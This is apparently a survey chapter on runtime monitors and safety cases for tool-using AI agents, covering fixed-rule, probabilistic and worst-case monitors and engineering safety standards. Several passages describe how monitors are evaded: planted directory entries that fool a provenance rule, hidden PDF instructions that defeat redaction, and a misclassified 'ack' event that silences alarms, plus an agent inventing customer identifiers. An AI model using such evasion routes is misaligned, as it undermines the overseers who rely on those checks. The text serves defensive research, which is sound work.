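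No single fallback works for every office task the way braking does for a vehicle. An agent can often restore a deleted file or an old permission, but it can't recall an email the vendor has read. A company can reduce the problem by having the agent prepare and check all the steps before it carries out the first irreversible one, which is one advantage of verified plans. Otherwise, the fallback has to depend on which action the monitor blocks. Saving a blocked email as a draft and telling the employee is probably safe. After a cancellation, however, someone may need to act within the hour, and nobody may read the draft in time.

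Stopping can even be the wrong response for machines. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) asked a language model to write a rule to prevent a self-driving car from colliding with obstacles. The model's rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the human-written rule adjusted the car's distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

### AgentSpec's rules and results

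AgentSpec is a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they are all true. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. For the office, the trigger could be an outgoing email, the conditions could be that the address is outside the company and $B$ isn't empty, and the response could be to stop. The software can intervene before an action, after its result comes back, and when the agent declares the task finished.

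The monitor can respond to a broken rule in four ways: stop the agent, ask the user, carry out an action chosen in advance, or tell the agent's model which rule it broke and let it try something else. The last option lets an untrusted model choose the next action, which is fine as long as the monitor checks that action too.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive a car. The code agent received 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online, and prepared to run a program in 422 cases. The monitor flagged 333 programs and missed 89. Of those it missed, 58 were in two categories where inspection showed that the agent hadn't written the requested flaw. Excluding those categories, the monitor caught 91%. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run. They had written the rules from descriptions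 of the same risks they tested, so the monitor would probably do worse on a danger nobody had described.

The robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks with a monitor, after completing up to 79% of them in some categories without one. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The car obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical coding task took 25 seconds.

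Rules written by a language model were less reliable. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, produced rules that caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some of its rules were too narrow and covered only the sensitive files named in its examples. Others were too broad, such as a ban on pouring any liquid, which would also stop the robot from watering plants.

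### A test on recorded attacks

Many harmful runs consist of calls that look harmless one at a time, so a monitor needs rules that take earlier calls into account. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested such rules by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. They used 6,803 runs of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with hidden instructions, and 483 attacks from the STAC collection, where a chain of ordinary calls leads to a harmful one. Because no agent was running, the study shows when the monitor would have raised an alarm but not how an agent would have reacted to a block.

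The five general rules from Kekatos and colleagues each require approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending something out. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on how common attacks are. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, about one alarm in 420 would be real at these rates. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the general rules to choose which runs people should review, not to block calls.

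The alarms sometimes came too late to serve as warnings. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7%. A monitor that blocks calls could still have prevented the attacks in the second group.

Much of the imprecision comes from the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore becomes "no payment", which a list of forbidden words could enforce just as well. In STAC, approval came before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 cases. By contrast, users talk with the agent throughout in $\tau$-bench, an earlier version of the customer service benchmark $\tau^2$-bench, and they gave permission before a change in 52.5% of recorded runs. The three attack collections that Kekatos and colleagues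 examined also lack timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old".

Rules about where data came from did better. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against all payments without approval flagged 44% of harmless runs. A rule against paying anyone who hadn't already appeared in the account records flagged 24%, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for office emails, which flagged only recipients missing from earlier directory entries, reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. This model had only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs, but the improvement also appeared in the combined runs of many models.

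Such a rule is only as reliable as the record it consults. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run, formatted like a directory entry and containing the attacker's details. This made the monitor treat the attacker as a known contact in 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the office runs. They then changed the rule to trust a contact only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then failed in every run, while detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the directory could still evade the rule.

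On runs without the planted line, the weak and strong versions of the rule gave identical results, so an ordinary test would not have shown which one was safe. The strong version also needs logs that record which tool produced each piece of data and for which request, so an office that logs only "email sent" couldn't apply it. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source, the approval and the state before and after.

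Classifying the events also caused problems. The monitor recognised approvals by looking for certain strings in tool names, including "ack", for "acknowledge". It therefore counted adding someone to Slack, a messaging service, as an approval, which silenced every later alarm in the same run. The monitor had applied its formula correctly to a misclassified event, and the researchers found and corrected the error. Three other monitoring programs, one with a formally verified algorithm, matched MonPoly on all 347 of its STAC alarms, but this comparison could not reveal classification errors because all the programs would give the same result for a misclassified event.

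### The verifier tax

Blocking a call protects the company only from that call, and the agent still has to find another way to do its job. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens next on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from $\tau$-bench. The study tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. Each combination of task, model and arrangement was run three times, for 2,970 runs in total.

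In the first arrangement, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that checked each proposal for general correctness. In the third, the verifier also received explicit safety rules. When the verifier rejected a proposal, the model received the reason and could revise the proposal. After three rejections in one turn, the system accepted the last proposal anyway.

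This verifier is a language model that can misjudge a call, and its third rejection is not enforced, so it is not a fixed-rule monitor. Only 28 runs reached a third rejection, so this exception had little effect on the results, but it would void a fixed-rule monitor's guarantee.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with safety rules |
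|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

The verifier stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet safe success was above 5% in only one setting. (The paper describes the 94% as a share of proposals in one place and of runs in another.) Sah and colleagues call this a "safety-capability gap". They say the verifier detects violations well enough, but the agent can't find a permitted alternative, so it repeats itself or stalls until it runs out of turns. Allowing more turns didn't help much. In a separate test of GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, success rose from 3.2% with 15 turns to 5.2% with 30, and was still 5.2% with 80.

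The "tax" is the extra processing. With a planner and verifier, the model processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly because every rejection and revision lengthened the text it had to process again at the next step. The planner accounts for some of this increase, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

Recovery did sometimes work. In one airline task, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a refund. The agent was about to agree when the verifier flagged the booking as more than 24 hours old and not refundable. The agent explained this, refused again when the customer insisted, and passed the case to a person, which was the correct outcome.

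The study's headline figures make it look like stronger evidence against monitors than it is. Safe success was at most 2.6% without a verifier, so verification can't have caused the low rates, and it slightly raised them for GLM-4-9B. These models failed most tasks anyway. Among the runs with a planner and verifier, 21.3% of those with no rejections or tool errors succeeded, compared with 18.7% of those with rejections but no tool errors, so rejections seem to have made success only a little less likely.

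The verifier's instructions may explain much of the rest. By far the most common violation for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks was inventing an identifier, which happened in 93.7% of runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and the agent completed the task. A verifier would have had to approve this call, because its instructions required it to approve every search for a customer's identity. Sah and colleagues suggest using ordinary code to check that every identifier comes from earlier in the session, which would probably catch such cases. They didn't test this, and no other team seems to have repeated the experiment.

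### Later results with stronger models

Monitoring appears to reduce task completion much less for more capable agents. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a monitor whose policies are written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. On $\tau^2$-bench, agents without the monitor completed 72.7% of tasks, and at least 33 of their calls changed data in ways the policy forbids. The monitor denied 1,702 calls, and none of them went through. Agents that received an explanation of each denial completed 70.9% of tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. Agents that received only a refusal completed 68.9%, which is probably a real drop.

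The effect varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 percentage points for Qwen3.5-2B to a loss of 6.5 for the much larger Qwen3.8-27B, so larger models don't necessarily lose less. The high safe success rates that He and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 4.6 also came from a system with a monitor, although other parts of the system helped.

A monitor can even raise an agent's success rate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short Python checks on a tool's arguments and the current state of the database. It found cases in which the agent completed its task because a check blocked a forbidden call that would have silently corrupted the data beyond the agent's ability to recover. In the office example, a block on overwriting the original budget with its redacted version would help in the same way.

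Even a stronger language model doesn't remove the need for fixed rules. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-6-luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, on judging whether proposed calls complied with a written policy. All of them made errors, and a model trained specifically for the task still let through about 8% of attacks. A fixed rule makes no such errors on the calls it covers, but someone has to write the policy in terms that ordinary code can check.

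If the monitor returns only "Email blocked" at step 5 of the office agent's run, the agent has to guess what went wrong, and it might try another address or split the message in two. With a fuller message, such as "Email blocked because budget.xlsx has not been redacted", the agent can see that it needs to redact the file first.

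## Runtime monitors that calculate a probability of violation

A monitor with fixed rules needs a definite answer about whether a file is confidential, and it acts only at the call that would break a rule. Two recent monitors instead calculate the probability of a violation. ProbGuard estimates how likely an agent is to do something unsafe later in its run, so it can intervene several steps earlier. A method published in June 2026 by a team led by Google DeepMind uses the error rates of classifiers and redaction tools to calculate the highest probability of a leak consistent with those rates. Both compare the result with a threshold, as AURA does with its score, but neither uses a language model to assign the number.

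### A Markov chain for the office agent

ProbGuard uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a model of a system is to satisfy a formula in temporal logic. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the technique to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove that algorithms with random steps were correct. Safety engineers later adopted it. In a failure mode and effects analysis, for example, they used it to check two airbag designs against safety standards and find the causes of violations.

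The simplest model is a Markov chain, as in FRIESA-K. Suppose the company has records of 322 tasks by its office agent (the counts here are invented). The records include, for each moment, whether the agent holds unredacted confidential text and whether it has opened an email to an outside address. These yes-or-no facts, called predicates, reduce thousands of possible situations to a few states.

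| State | What the agent did next | Probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: holds no unredacted confidential text | Finished the task 300 times, read a confidential file 100 times | 0.96 |
| Holding: has such text, no outside email open | Redacted it 60 times, opened an outside email 30 times, finished 10 times | 0.85 |
| Drafting: has such text and an outside email open | Redacted it 18 times, sent it 12 times | 0.58 |

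The last column comes from three equations, one for each state. An agent in the clean state finishes safely 75% of the time and moves to the holding state 25% of the time, so its probability of staying safe is $x_C = 0.75 + 0.25\,x_H$. In the same way,

$$x_H = 0.1 + 0.6\,x_C + 0.3\,x_D, \qquad x_D = 0.6\,x_C$$

For larger chains, a program such as PRISM solves the equations. The engineer enters the query $P_{=?}\,[\,G\,\neg\,\text{unsafe}\,]$ to get the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state.

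The monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would interrupt every run in which the agent read a confidential file, although 85% of those runs would end safely without intervention. With a threshold of 0.7, it would wait until the agent opened the outside email. With a threshold of 0.5, it would never intervene, and all 12 leaks in the records would have happened.

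### ProbGuard in a simulated household

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, learn such chains from recordings. An expert defines the unsafe state and the predicates. In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, so the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether ten minutes have passed. The software then counts how often each state followed each other state. It adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible:

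$$\hat{P}(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the number of moves out of state $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of possible next states. The extra 1 keeps the chain from assigning a fire zero probability just because no recording contains one. It also makes the monitor cautious when there is little data. With eight recorded moves out of a state that has three possible next states, an unsafe next state that never occurred still gets a probability of 1/11, or 9%.

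When the probability of staying safe drops below the threshold, ProbGuard can stop the agent. It can also add an alert to the agent's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the risky transition. The agent may ignore the alert, so this option does not enforce the rule.

Wang and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks, using an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows their results. Any monitor that stops runs will reduce unsafe outcomes, because a stopped agent does nothing. For comparison, the last column therefore adds a calculation of the unsafe rate if runs had been stopped at random, often enough to leave the same share of tasks completed.

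| Response | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe with random stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13.9% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |
| Re-prompt below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |

At the strictest threshold, unsafe outcomes fell by 94%, but completed tasks fell by 82%. Random stops would have achieved most of that safety gain at the same cost, although the chain does clearly improve on them. Re-prompting looks much better. It cut unsafe outcomes by about two-thirds and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks. (Dantas and colleagues give 80.4% as the completion rate itself, which was 47.74%.)

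It is less clear whether the calculated probability caused the re-prompting result. In Tang and colleagues' tests of a different agent, safety instructions alone prevented many unsafe runs. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with reminders given at every step or at random steps, so we can't tell whether the timing of the reminders mattered or just the reminders themselves. They also compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec, a fixed-rule monitor that three of them built earlier, but report only that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens, not which monitor prevented more harm.

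Dantas and colleagues suggest that probabilistic monitors avoid the verifier tax because they warn people instead of blocking the agent. That may be true of some designs, but no people took part in these tests, and the version that stopped the agent kept it from completing nearly five of every six tasks it would otherwise have completed.

### Early warnings and false alarms in driving

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten code and contains no language model. The monitor raised an alarm before the violation in all seven scenarios where the car broke a traffic law or crashed. They measured false alarms on safe drives from six other scenarios.

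| Threshold | Warning time before the violation | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports warnings of up to 38.66 seconds "at stricter thresholds". At that threshold, the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the long warning has little value. The results that matter are those at a threshold of 0.3, and they are mixed. Four of the seven warnings came more than six seconds ahead, but the other three came less than a second ahead, including one that left only a hundredth of a second to react. Six scenarios are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because six independent drives without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 39%.

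The best threshold for driving would be a poor choice for the household agent. Stopping below 0.3 caused no false alarms in driving, but it still left 29% of household runs unsafe. A company therefore can't copy a threshold from another setting, even though both thresholds are probabilities.

### The guarantee and the missing recordings

Wang and colleagues prove that with enough recordings the calculated probability $\hat{P}$ is close to the true one:

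$$\Pr\left(\,|\hat{P} - P| \le 0.1\,\right) \ge 0.95$$

If the monitor calculates 0.86, the true probability of staying safe is between 0.76 and 0.96, with 95% confidence. The household agent needs between 530 and about 100,000 recordings for this guarantee, depending on the task. The car needs 185 to 1,016 for a weaker version. Wang and colleagues used 30 per scenario, so their experiments don't have the guarantee. They say so, and explain that they wanted to test whether the monitor gives useful warnings with a realistic amount of data.

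A standard formula gives a sense of what 30 recordings can support. If each of $n$ independent runs either stays safe or doesn't, then with 95% confidence the observed share is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the true probability. This is 0.1 for 185 runs and 0.25 for 30. A calculated 0.86 could then mean anything from 0.61 to 1, a range that includes two of the thresholds in the household table.

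Some chains need far more data because a tiny error in one transition can grow into a large error over a whole run. Suppose a car stays in the same state 99.998% of the time and otherwise has equal chances, 0.001% each, of arriving or crashing. It will eventually crash with probability 0.5. If engineers estimate the crash transition at 0.003% instead, the calculated probability becomes 0.75. In Apollo's chains, the car also stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. Because of this, Wang and colleagues gave up adding 1 to the counts for the car, so a transition missing from the recordings gets a probability of zero.

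### What the current state leaves out

A Markov chain's probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. In the office records, the agent opened an outside email 30 times while it held confidential text, and leaked the text 12 times. Suppose that in 15 of those 30 cases it had just read a PDF from the vendor, and that all 12 leaks were among them. The leak rate would be 80% after a PDF and zero otherwise. The chain gives a 40% chance of a leak at the next step in both cases, so it underestimates the risk after a PDF and raises false alarms about ordinary work.

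Engineers can repair this by adding the missing history to the state. ProbGuard does so for traffic laws with deadlines. One law requires a car to start moving within ten seconds of a green light, so the state includes a countdown. The office could add a predicate for whether the agent has read anything from outside the company. But each new predicate can double the number of states, and the records have to include enough visits to each one. Someone also has to think of the predicate, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice. A million recordings would make the office chain's estimate more precise, but it would still be 40% for both kinds of email.

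The chain also describes the agent as it was during the recordings, and ProbGuard doesn't update the chain. The agent would behave differently with a new language model or just after receiving an alert. Dantas and colleagues mention a related system, AgentGuard, that keeps learning its model of the agent while the agent runs. That should help with gradual change, but the first attack of a new kind would still be missing from the data.

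Probabilistic model checking can leave some choices unpredicted. A Markov decision process can include choices without probabilities, and the checker calculates the worst result that any sequence of those choices could produce. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe its use in security, where an attacker trying to work out a PIN makes the choices. For the office agent this would be too pessimistic, because a language model free to choose anything could read the budget, open an email and send it. The worst-case probability of staying safe would therefore be 0 in all three states. ProbGuard can give a more useful number only by assuming that the agent will behave roughly as it did in the recordings.

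### Two messages and the worst case

The DeepMind-led method calculates the risk of the call an agent is about to make from what the agent has already done, without predicting its next steps. In the main example of *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, a user has sent an agent two messages, one with a project's unreleased revenue figures and one that asks for a press release about them. The agent is about to send text based on both messages to an outside service. A policy forbids this if either message contains sensitive information about a certain company. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of being sensitive and the second 0.25.

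A monitor that applies a cut-off of 0.5 to each message would let both through, because their probabilities of being sensitive are 0.45 and 0.25. But the policy depends on whether at least one of them is sensitive. If the two are independent, that probability is $1 - 0.55 \times 0.75 \approx 0.59$, which is above the cut-off. Independence is hard to justify here, because both messages are about the same project. If the second message is sensitive only when the first is, the probability is 0.45. If they are never both sensitive, it is 0.70.

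To find the highest possible value in general, the method solves a linear program, which maximises a sum under constraints that are themselves sums. It assigns a probability to every combination of facts. For two messages there are four combinations: both sensitive ($p_{11}$), only the first ($p_{10}$), only the second ($p_{01}$) and neither ($p_{00}$). The method maximises

$$p_{11} + p_{10} + p_{01}$$

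subject to

$$p_{11} + p_{10} = 0.45, \qquad p_{11} + p_{01} = 0.25$$

with all four probabilities adding up to 1 and none below 0. Adding the two constraints shows that the sum to be maximised equals $0.70 - p_{11}$. Its highest value is therefore 0.70, when $p_{11}$ is 0.

For longer tasks, the method also needs a rule for each tool. A copy is sensitive if the original is, a merged file is sensitive if either source is, and a redacted file is sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed. The researchers write these rules in Datalog, a language for logical rules. Suppose the budget is sensitive with probability 0.9, and the office agent redacts it with a tool that fails 10% of the time. The agent then merges the result with a floor plan that is sensitive with probability 0.2 and prepares to email the merged file. With these numbers, which come from the paper, the chance of a leak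 is 30% in the worst case and 27.2% assuming independence. A monitor that blocks at 30% would stop the email only if it used the worst-case figure.

If the company knows something about the correlations, it can add this as a constraint. For instance, knowing that the two messages tend to be sensitive together would lower the worst case from 0.70 to 0.59.

### A faster calculation that errs towards blocking

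The number of combinations doubles with each added fact, so a task with 30 facts has more than a billion of them. The researchers therefore use a semidefinite relaxation, which takes less computation. It keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which for 30 facts is 465 numbers. These numbers must satisfy the tool rules, and the matrix they form must meet a condition that holds for every real probability distribution.

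Some impossible sets of probabilities also satisfy the matrix condition. One example is three files that are each sensitive with probability 0.5, where any two are both sensitive with probability 0.125. The chance that at least one is sensitive would then have to be at least $1.5 - 3 \times 0.125 = 1.125$. Since the calculation that uses this condition searches all the real distributions and some impossible ones, its maximum can't be lower than the true worst case. It can be higher, so the monitor may block a call that the exact calculation would allow, but it never allows a call that the exact calculation would block.

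The tests used recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, 197 from Intercode and 377 from ATBench. The table shows the Intercode results. The first number in each cell is the percentage of calls above the risk threshold that the monitor blocked, and the second is the percentage of its blocks that were correct.

| Method | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-off for each fact | 71.6 / 98.6 | 70.2 / 100 | 93.9 / 96.9 |
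| Simulation that assumes independence | 60.0 / 100 | 70.2 / 100 | 63.6 / 100 |
| Praline | 100 / 97.9 | 100 / 97.9 | 100 / 97.1 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Praline, an earlier system from *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025), also allows for correlations. It took about a second per Intercode run and seven seconds per ATBench run, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 seconds for the relaxation. On a third benchmark, on leaks in cryptographic software, Praline was about six times faster than the relaxation. The relaxation's only unnecessary blocks were on ATBench at the 0.8 threshold, where 98.3% of its blocks were correct.

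A call counted as a violation if its exact worst-case risk was above the threshold, and the researchers generated the classifier probabilities and redaction failure rates at random, so these percentages don't measure how many leaks the method prevents. Under that definition, the 100% in the first position follows from the proof and would hold for any data, apart from numerical errors. The second number is more informative because the proof doesn't ensure that the relaxation will be close to the exact answer. But the researchers could calculate the exact answer only for small tasks, with at most 12 input facts and rules in total, so the relaxation's accuracy on longer tasks is unclear.

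The comparison also makes assuming independence look worse than it is. The simulation picked each input at random between a lower and an upper bound, whereas the worst-case calculation could use the upper bounds. When a second experiment used the upper bounds in the simulation too, it blocked 95.8%, 83.0% and 93.9% of the violations at the three thresholds. Much of the original gap apparently came from the choice of inputs. Assuming independence still missed some violations, and it caused many false alarms when the files were known to be strongly correlated.

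The worst-case probability becomes less useful as a task grows. Suppose the office agent combines 20 files, each with a 5% chance of being sensitive. If the sensitive cases never overlap, the probability that at least one file is sensitive is 100%, so a monitor with any threshold below that would block the email. The probability would be 64% if the files were independent and 5% if the sensitive cases overlapped completely. The researchers call this the method's main limitation.

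### When an attacker changes the error rates

The method's guarantee assumes that attackers can't make the tools fail more often than their stated error rates. Attackers may know the policy and the error rates, and even control the agent's instructions, but a redaction tool with a 10% failure rate must still fail at most 10% of the time. The paper gives two possible justifications for this assumption: the tools receive inputs only from trusted sources, or they are robust to anything an attacker can do to those inputs. The researchers don't test whether either condition holds in practice.

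In the office they might not. The vendor's PDF could contain a hidden instruction for the agent to spell out the budget's figures in words before redacting them. If the tool misses 80% of figures written that way, the true worst case for the merged file rises from 30% to 100%, but the monitor would still calculate 30% and might allow the email. The tool's rules can also fail to cover what the agent does. A rule for copying a file is simple, but many agents write their own scripts, and nobody can write rules for those scripts in advance.

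Even without an attacker, the inputs are uncertain. The paper suggests testing each tool and using a Clopper-Pearson bound as its failure rate. If a calculation uses ten such bounds, each with 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten are right may be as low as 50%. To have 95% confidence in the final answer, the company would need higher confidence in each bound, and therefore more tests.

### What a calculated number adds to a score

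The outputs of these monitors look much like assigned risk scores, but they support different claims.

| Output | Where the inputs come from | What the number is | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA's 28 out of 100 | Ratings and weights that people or a language model choose | A weighted average of judgements | The ratings, the weights and the choice of dimensions |
| ProbGuard's 0.86 | Counts from recorded runs | An estimate of the probability of staying safe | The predicates, enough recordings, and similar behaviour in future |
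| The worst-case method's 0.70 | Classifier probabilities and tested failure rates | An upper bound on the probability of a violation | The input probabilities and the rules for each tool |

An engineer can check the calculated probabilities against what happens. If ProbGuard estimates a 0.86 probability of staying safe on 1,000 occasions, about 860 of those runs should end safely when nobody intervenes. Wang and colleagues call their estimates well calibrated but report no such check. An upper bound is harder to refute. A bound of 0.70 is wrong only if the leak rate exceeds 70%, so a rate of 10% is consistent with it. No leak rate would show that AURA's score of 28 was wrong.

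A probability also lets the company choose its threshold by comparing costs. If an interruption costs $c$ and a leak costs $L$, interrupting the agent is worthwhile when the probability of a leak is above $c/L$. Suppose an employee's time to check an email costs $50 and a leaked budget costs $500,000. The monitor should then interrupt at any probability above 0.01%. Even with enough recordings, ProbGuard's guarantee allows an error of 10 percentage points, which is a thousand times that threshold. The worst-case method would need the probabilities for all the files in an email to add up to less than 0.01%. For 20 files, that is 0.0005% each, and it would take tests on about 600,000 files without an error to support that figure.

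The company would probably settle for a higher threshold so that the agent can get some work done. If it chose 1%, the worst-case method could approve an email with an expected loss of up to $5,000 to save the $50 cost of a check.

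## How safety standards and safety cases combine the methods

A company with a worksheet, some test results, a proof and a monitor still has to decide whether it has enough evidence to let the office agent send email. Safety standards settle part of this in advance by requiring more evidence when a failure could do more harm. The company then needs a safety case, which is an argument that connects the evidence to the decision.

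### Software without a failure rate

Under *MIL-STD-882E*, a Department of Defense standard, engineers normally grade a risk by its severity and probability. They grade software differently because, according to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. For software, they combine the severity of the mishap with how much control the software has.

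Software falls into five categories of control. Category 1 software acts on its own, and nothing can reliably intervene before a mishap. Category 2 software also acts on its own, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. In category 3, an operator or another system has to complete the command. Category 4 software only informs a decision, and category 5 software has no effect on safety.

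If a leaked budget would cost the company $2 million, the mishap is "Critical", and the required work depends on how the agent sends its email. The Department of Defense wrote the categories for software that controls hardware, so they fit an email agent only approximately.

| How the office agent sends email | Category | What engineers must analyse, besides in-depth safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
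| Through a monitor that can block it | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
| As a draft that an employee has to send | 3 | Requirements and architecture |

The monitor reduces the work needed on the agent, but it has to meet strict requirements too, because the standard's definition of a safety-critical item includes anything engineers install to mitigate a catastrophic or critical hazard. Adding the monitor is still worthwhile if it is a short program that people can read.

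If the team skips the required work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High for the agent that sends directly, Serious for the one with a monitor and Medium for the one that writes drafts. The program manager then has to pay for the missing work or formally accept the risk. Missing evidence therefore raises the recorded risk, whereas a failure mode worksheet leaves out any failure that nobody thought of.

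Doing the work gives confidence but no failure rate. For a language model, it may not even give much confidence, because an engineer could check every line of code without learning when the model will attach a budget.

### Integrity levels for cars and aircraft

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that MIL-STD-882E gives little guidance on which specific measures suit which level of risk. It proposes using ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, to help choose them.

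ISO 26262 covers failures of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 means drivers could rarely avoid the harm). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, not how often the failure happens. A look-up table turns the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

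The table matches a simple sum. Ratings that add up to 10 give level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. Steering that locks on a motorway could kill people (3), most drivers are often on fast roads (4), and few could avoid a crash (3), so the steering needs level D. If the failure were dangerous only in a situation most drivers meet less than once a year, exposure would be 1 and the level would be A. Adding ordinal ratings is no more principled than multiplying them to get an RPN, but the result only determines how much work to do, and nobody has to read it as a quantity of risk.

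For random hardware faults, ISO 26262 sets numerical targets, such as fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at level D. It sets no such target for software, which doesn't wear out but fails every time it receives an input that its authors handled incorrectly. For software, the standard instead lists methods for each level and how strongly it recommends them. It recommends formal verification, for example, only at levels C and D.

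Aviation has a similar scheme in DO-178C, the main guidance for software on aircraft. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, but DO-178C warns that meeting the objectives for a level doesn't establish the software's failure rate. This is consistent with Butler and Finelli's calculation that testing could not confirm such a low rate.

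Some of those objectives are not meaningful for a learned component. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a program's decision can by itself change that decision's outcome. A neural network's code contains very few decisions because almost all of it multiplies and adds. A handful of inputs might therefore satisfy the objective while leaving the network's behaviour nearly untested.

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. They must show that the method is sound, justify the assumptions behind each proof, and still run some tests on the real hardware. In the office, a proof that the ban on outside emails holds for every sequence of tool calls could replace many tests of the monitor's logic, but someone would still have to connect the monitor to the real mail server and check that blocked emails are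 not sent.

### What aviation and car bodies ask of learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) described its approach to AI in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. Aircraft developers usually break down the requirements for the whole system until each part has its own. EASA says that a learned component's behaviour may be hard to describe fully in this way and can't be separated from the data and training that produced it.

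The agency therefore wants evidence about the data as well as the finished model. It suggests that regulators ask how developers chose, labelled and protected their data, whether the data represent the conditions of use, and how the model handles new inputs and edge cases. It also suggests asking how the operator will notice drifting data, misuse or worse performance after deployment. These questions apply within a declared "operational domain", the conditions in which the developer claims the system works. For the office agent, that might be English-language requests for quotes from vendors already under contract.

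EASA sorts AI into four levels by its relationship with the user. Level 0 processes information with no link to decisions, Level 1 assists people, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 acts with little or no human intervention in real time. The office agent would be at Level 2 if an employee could watch and interrupt it. EASA adds that a person "in the loop" needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system.

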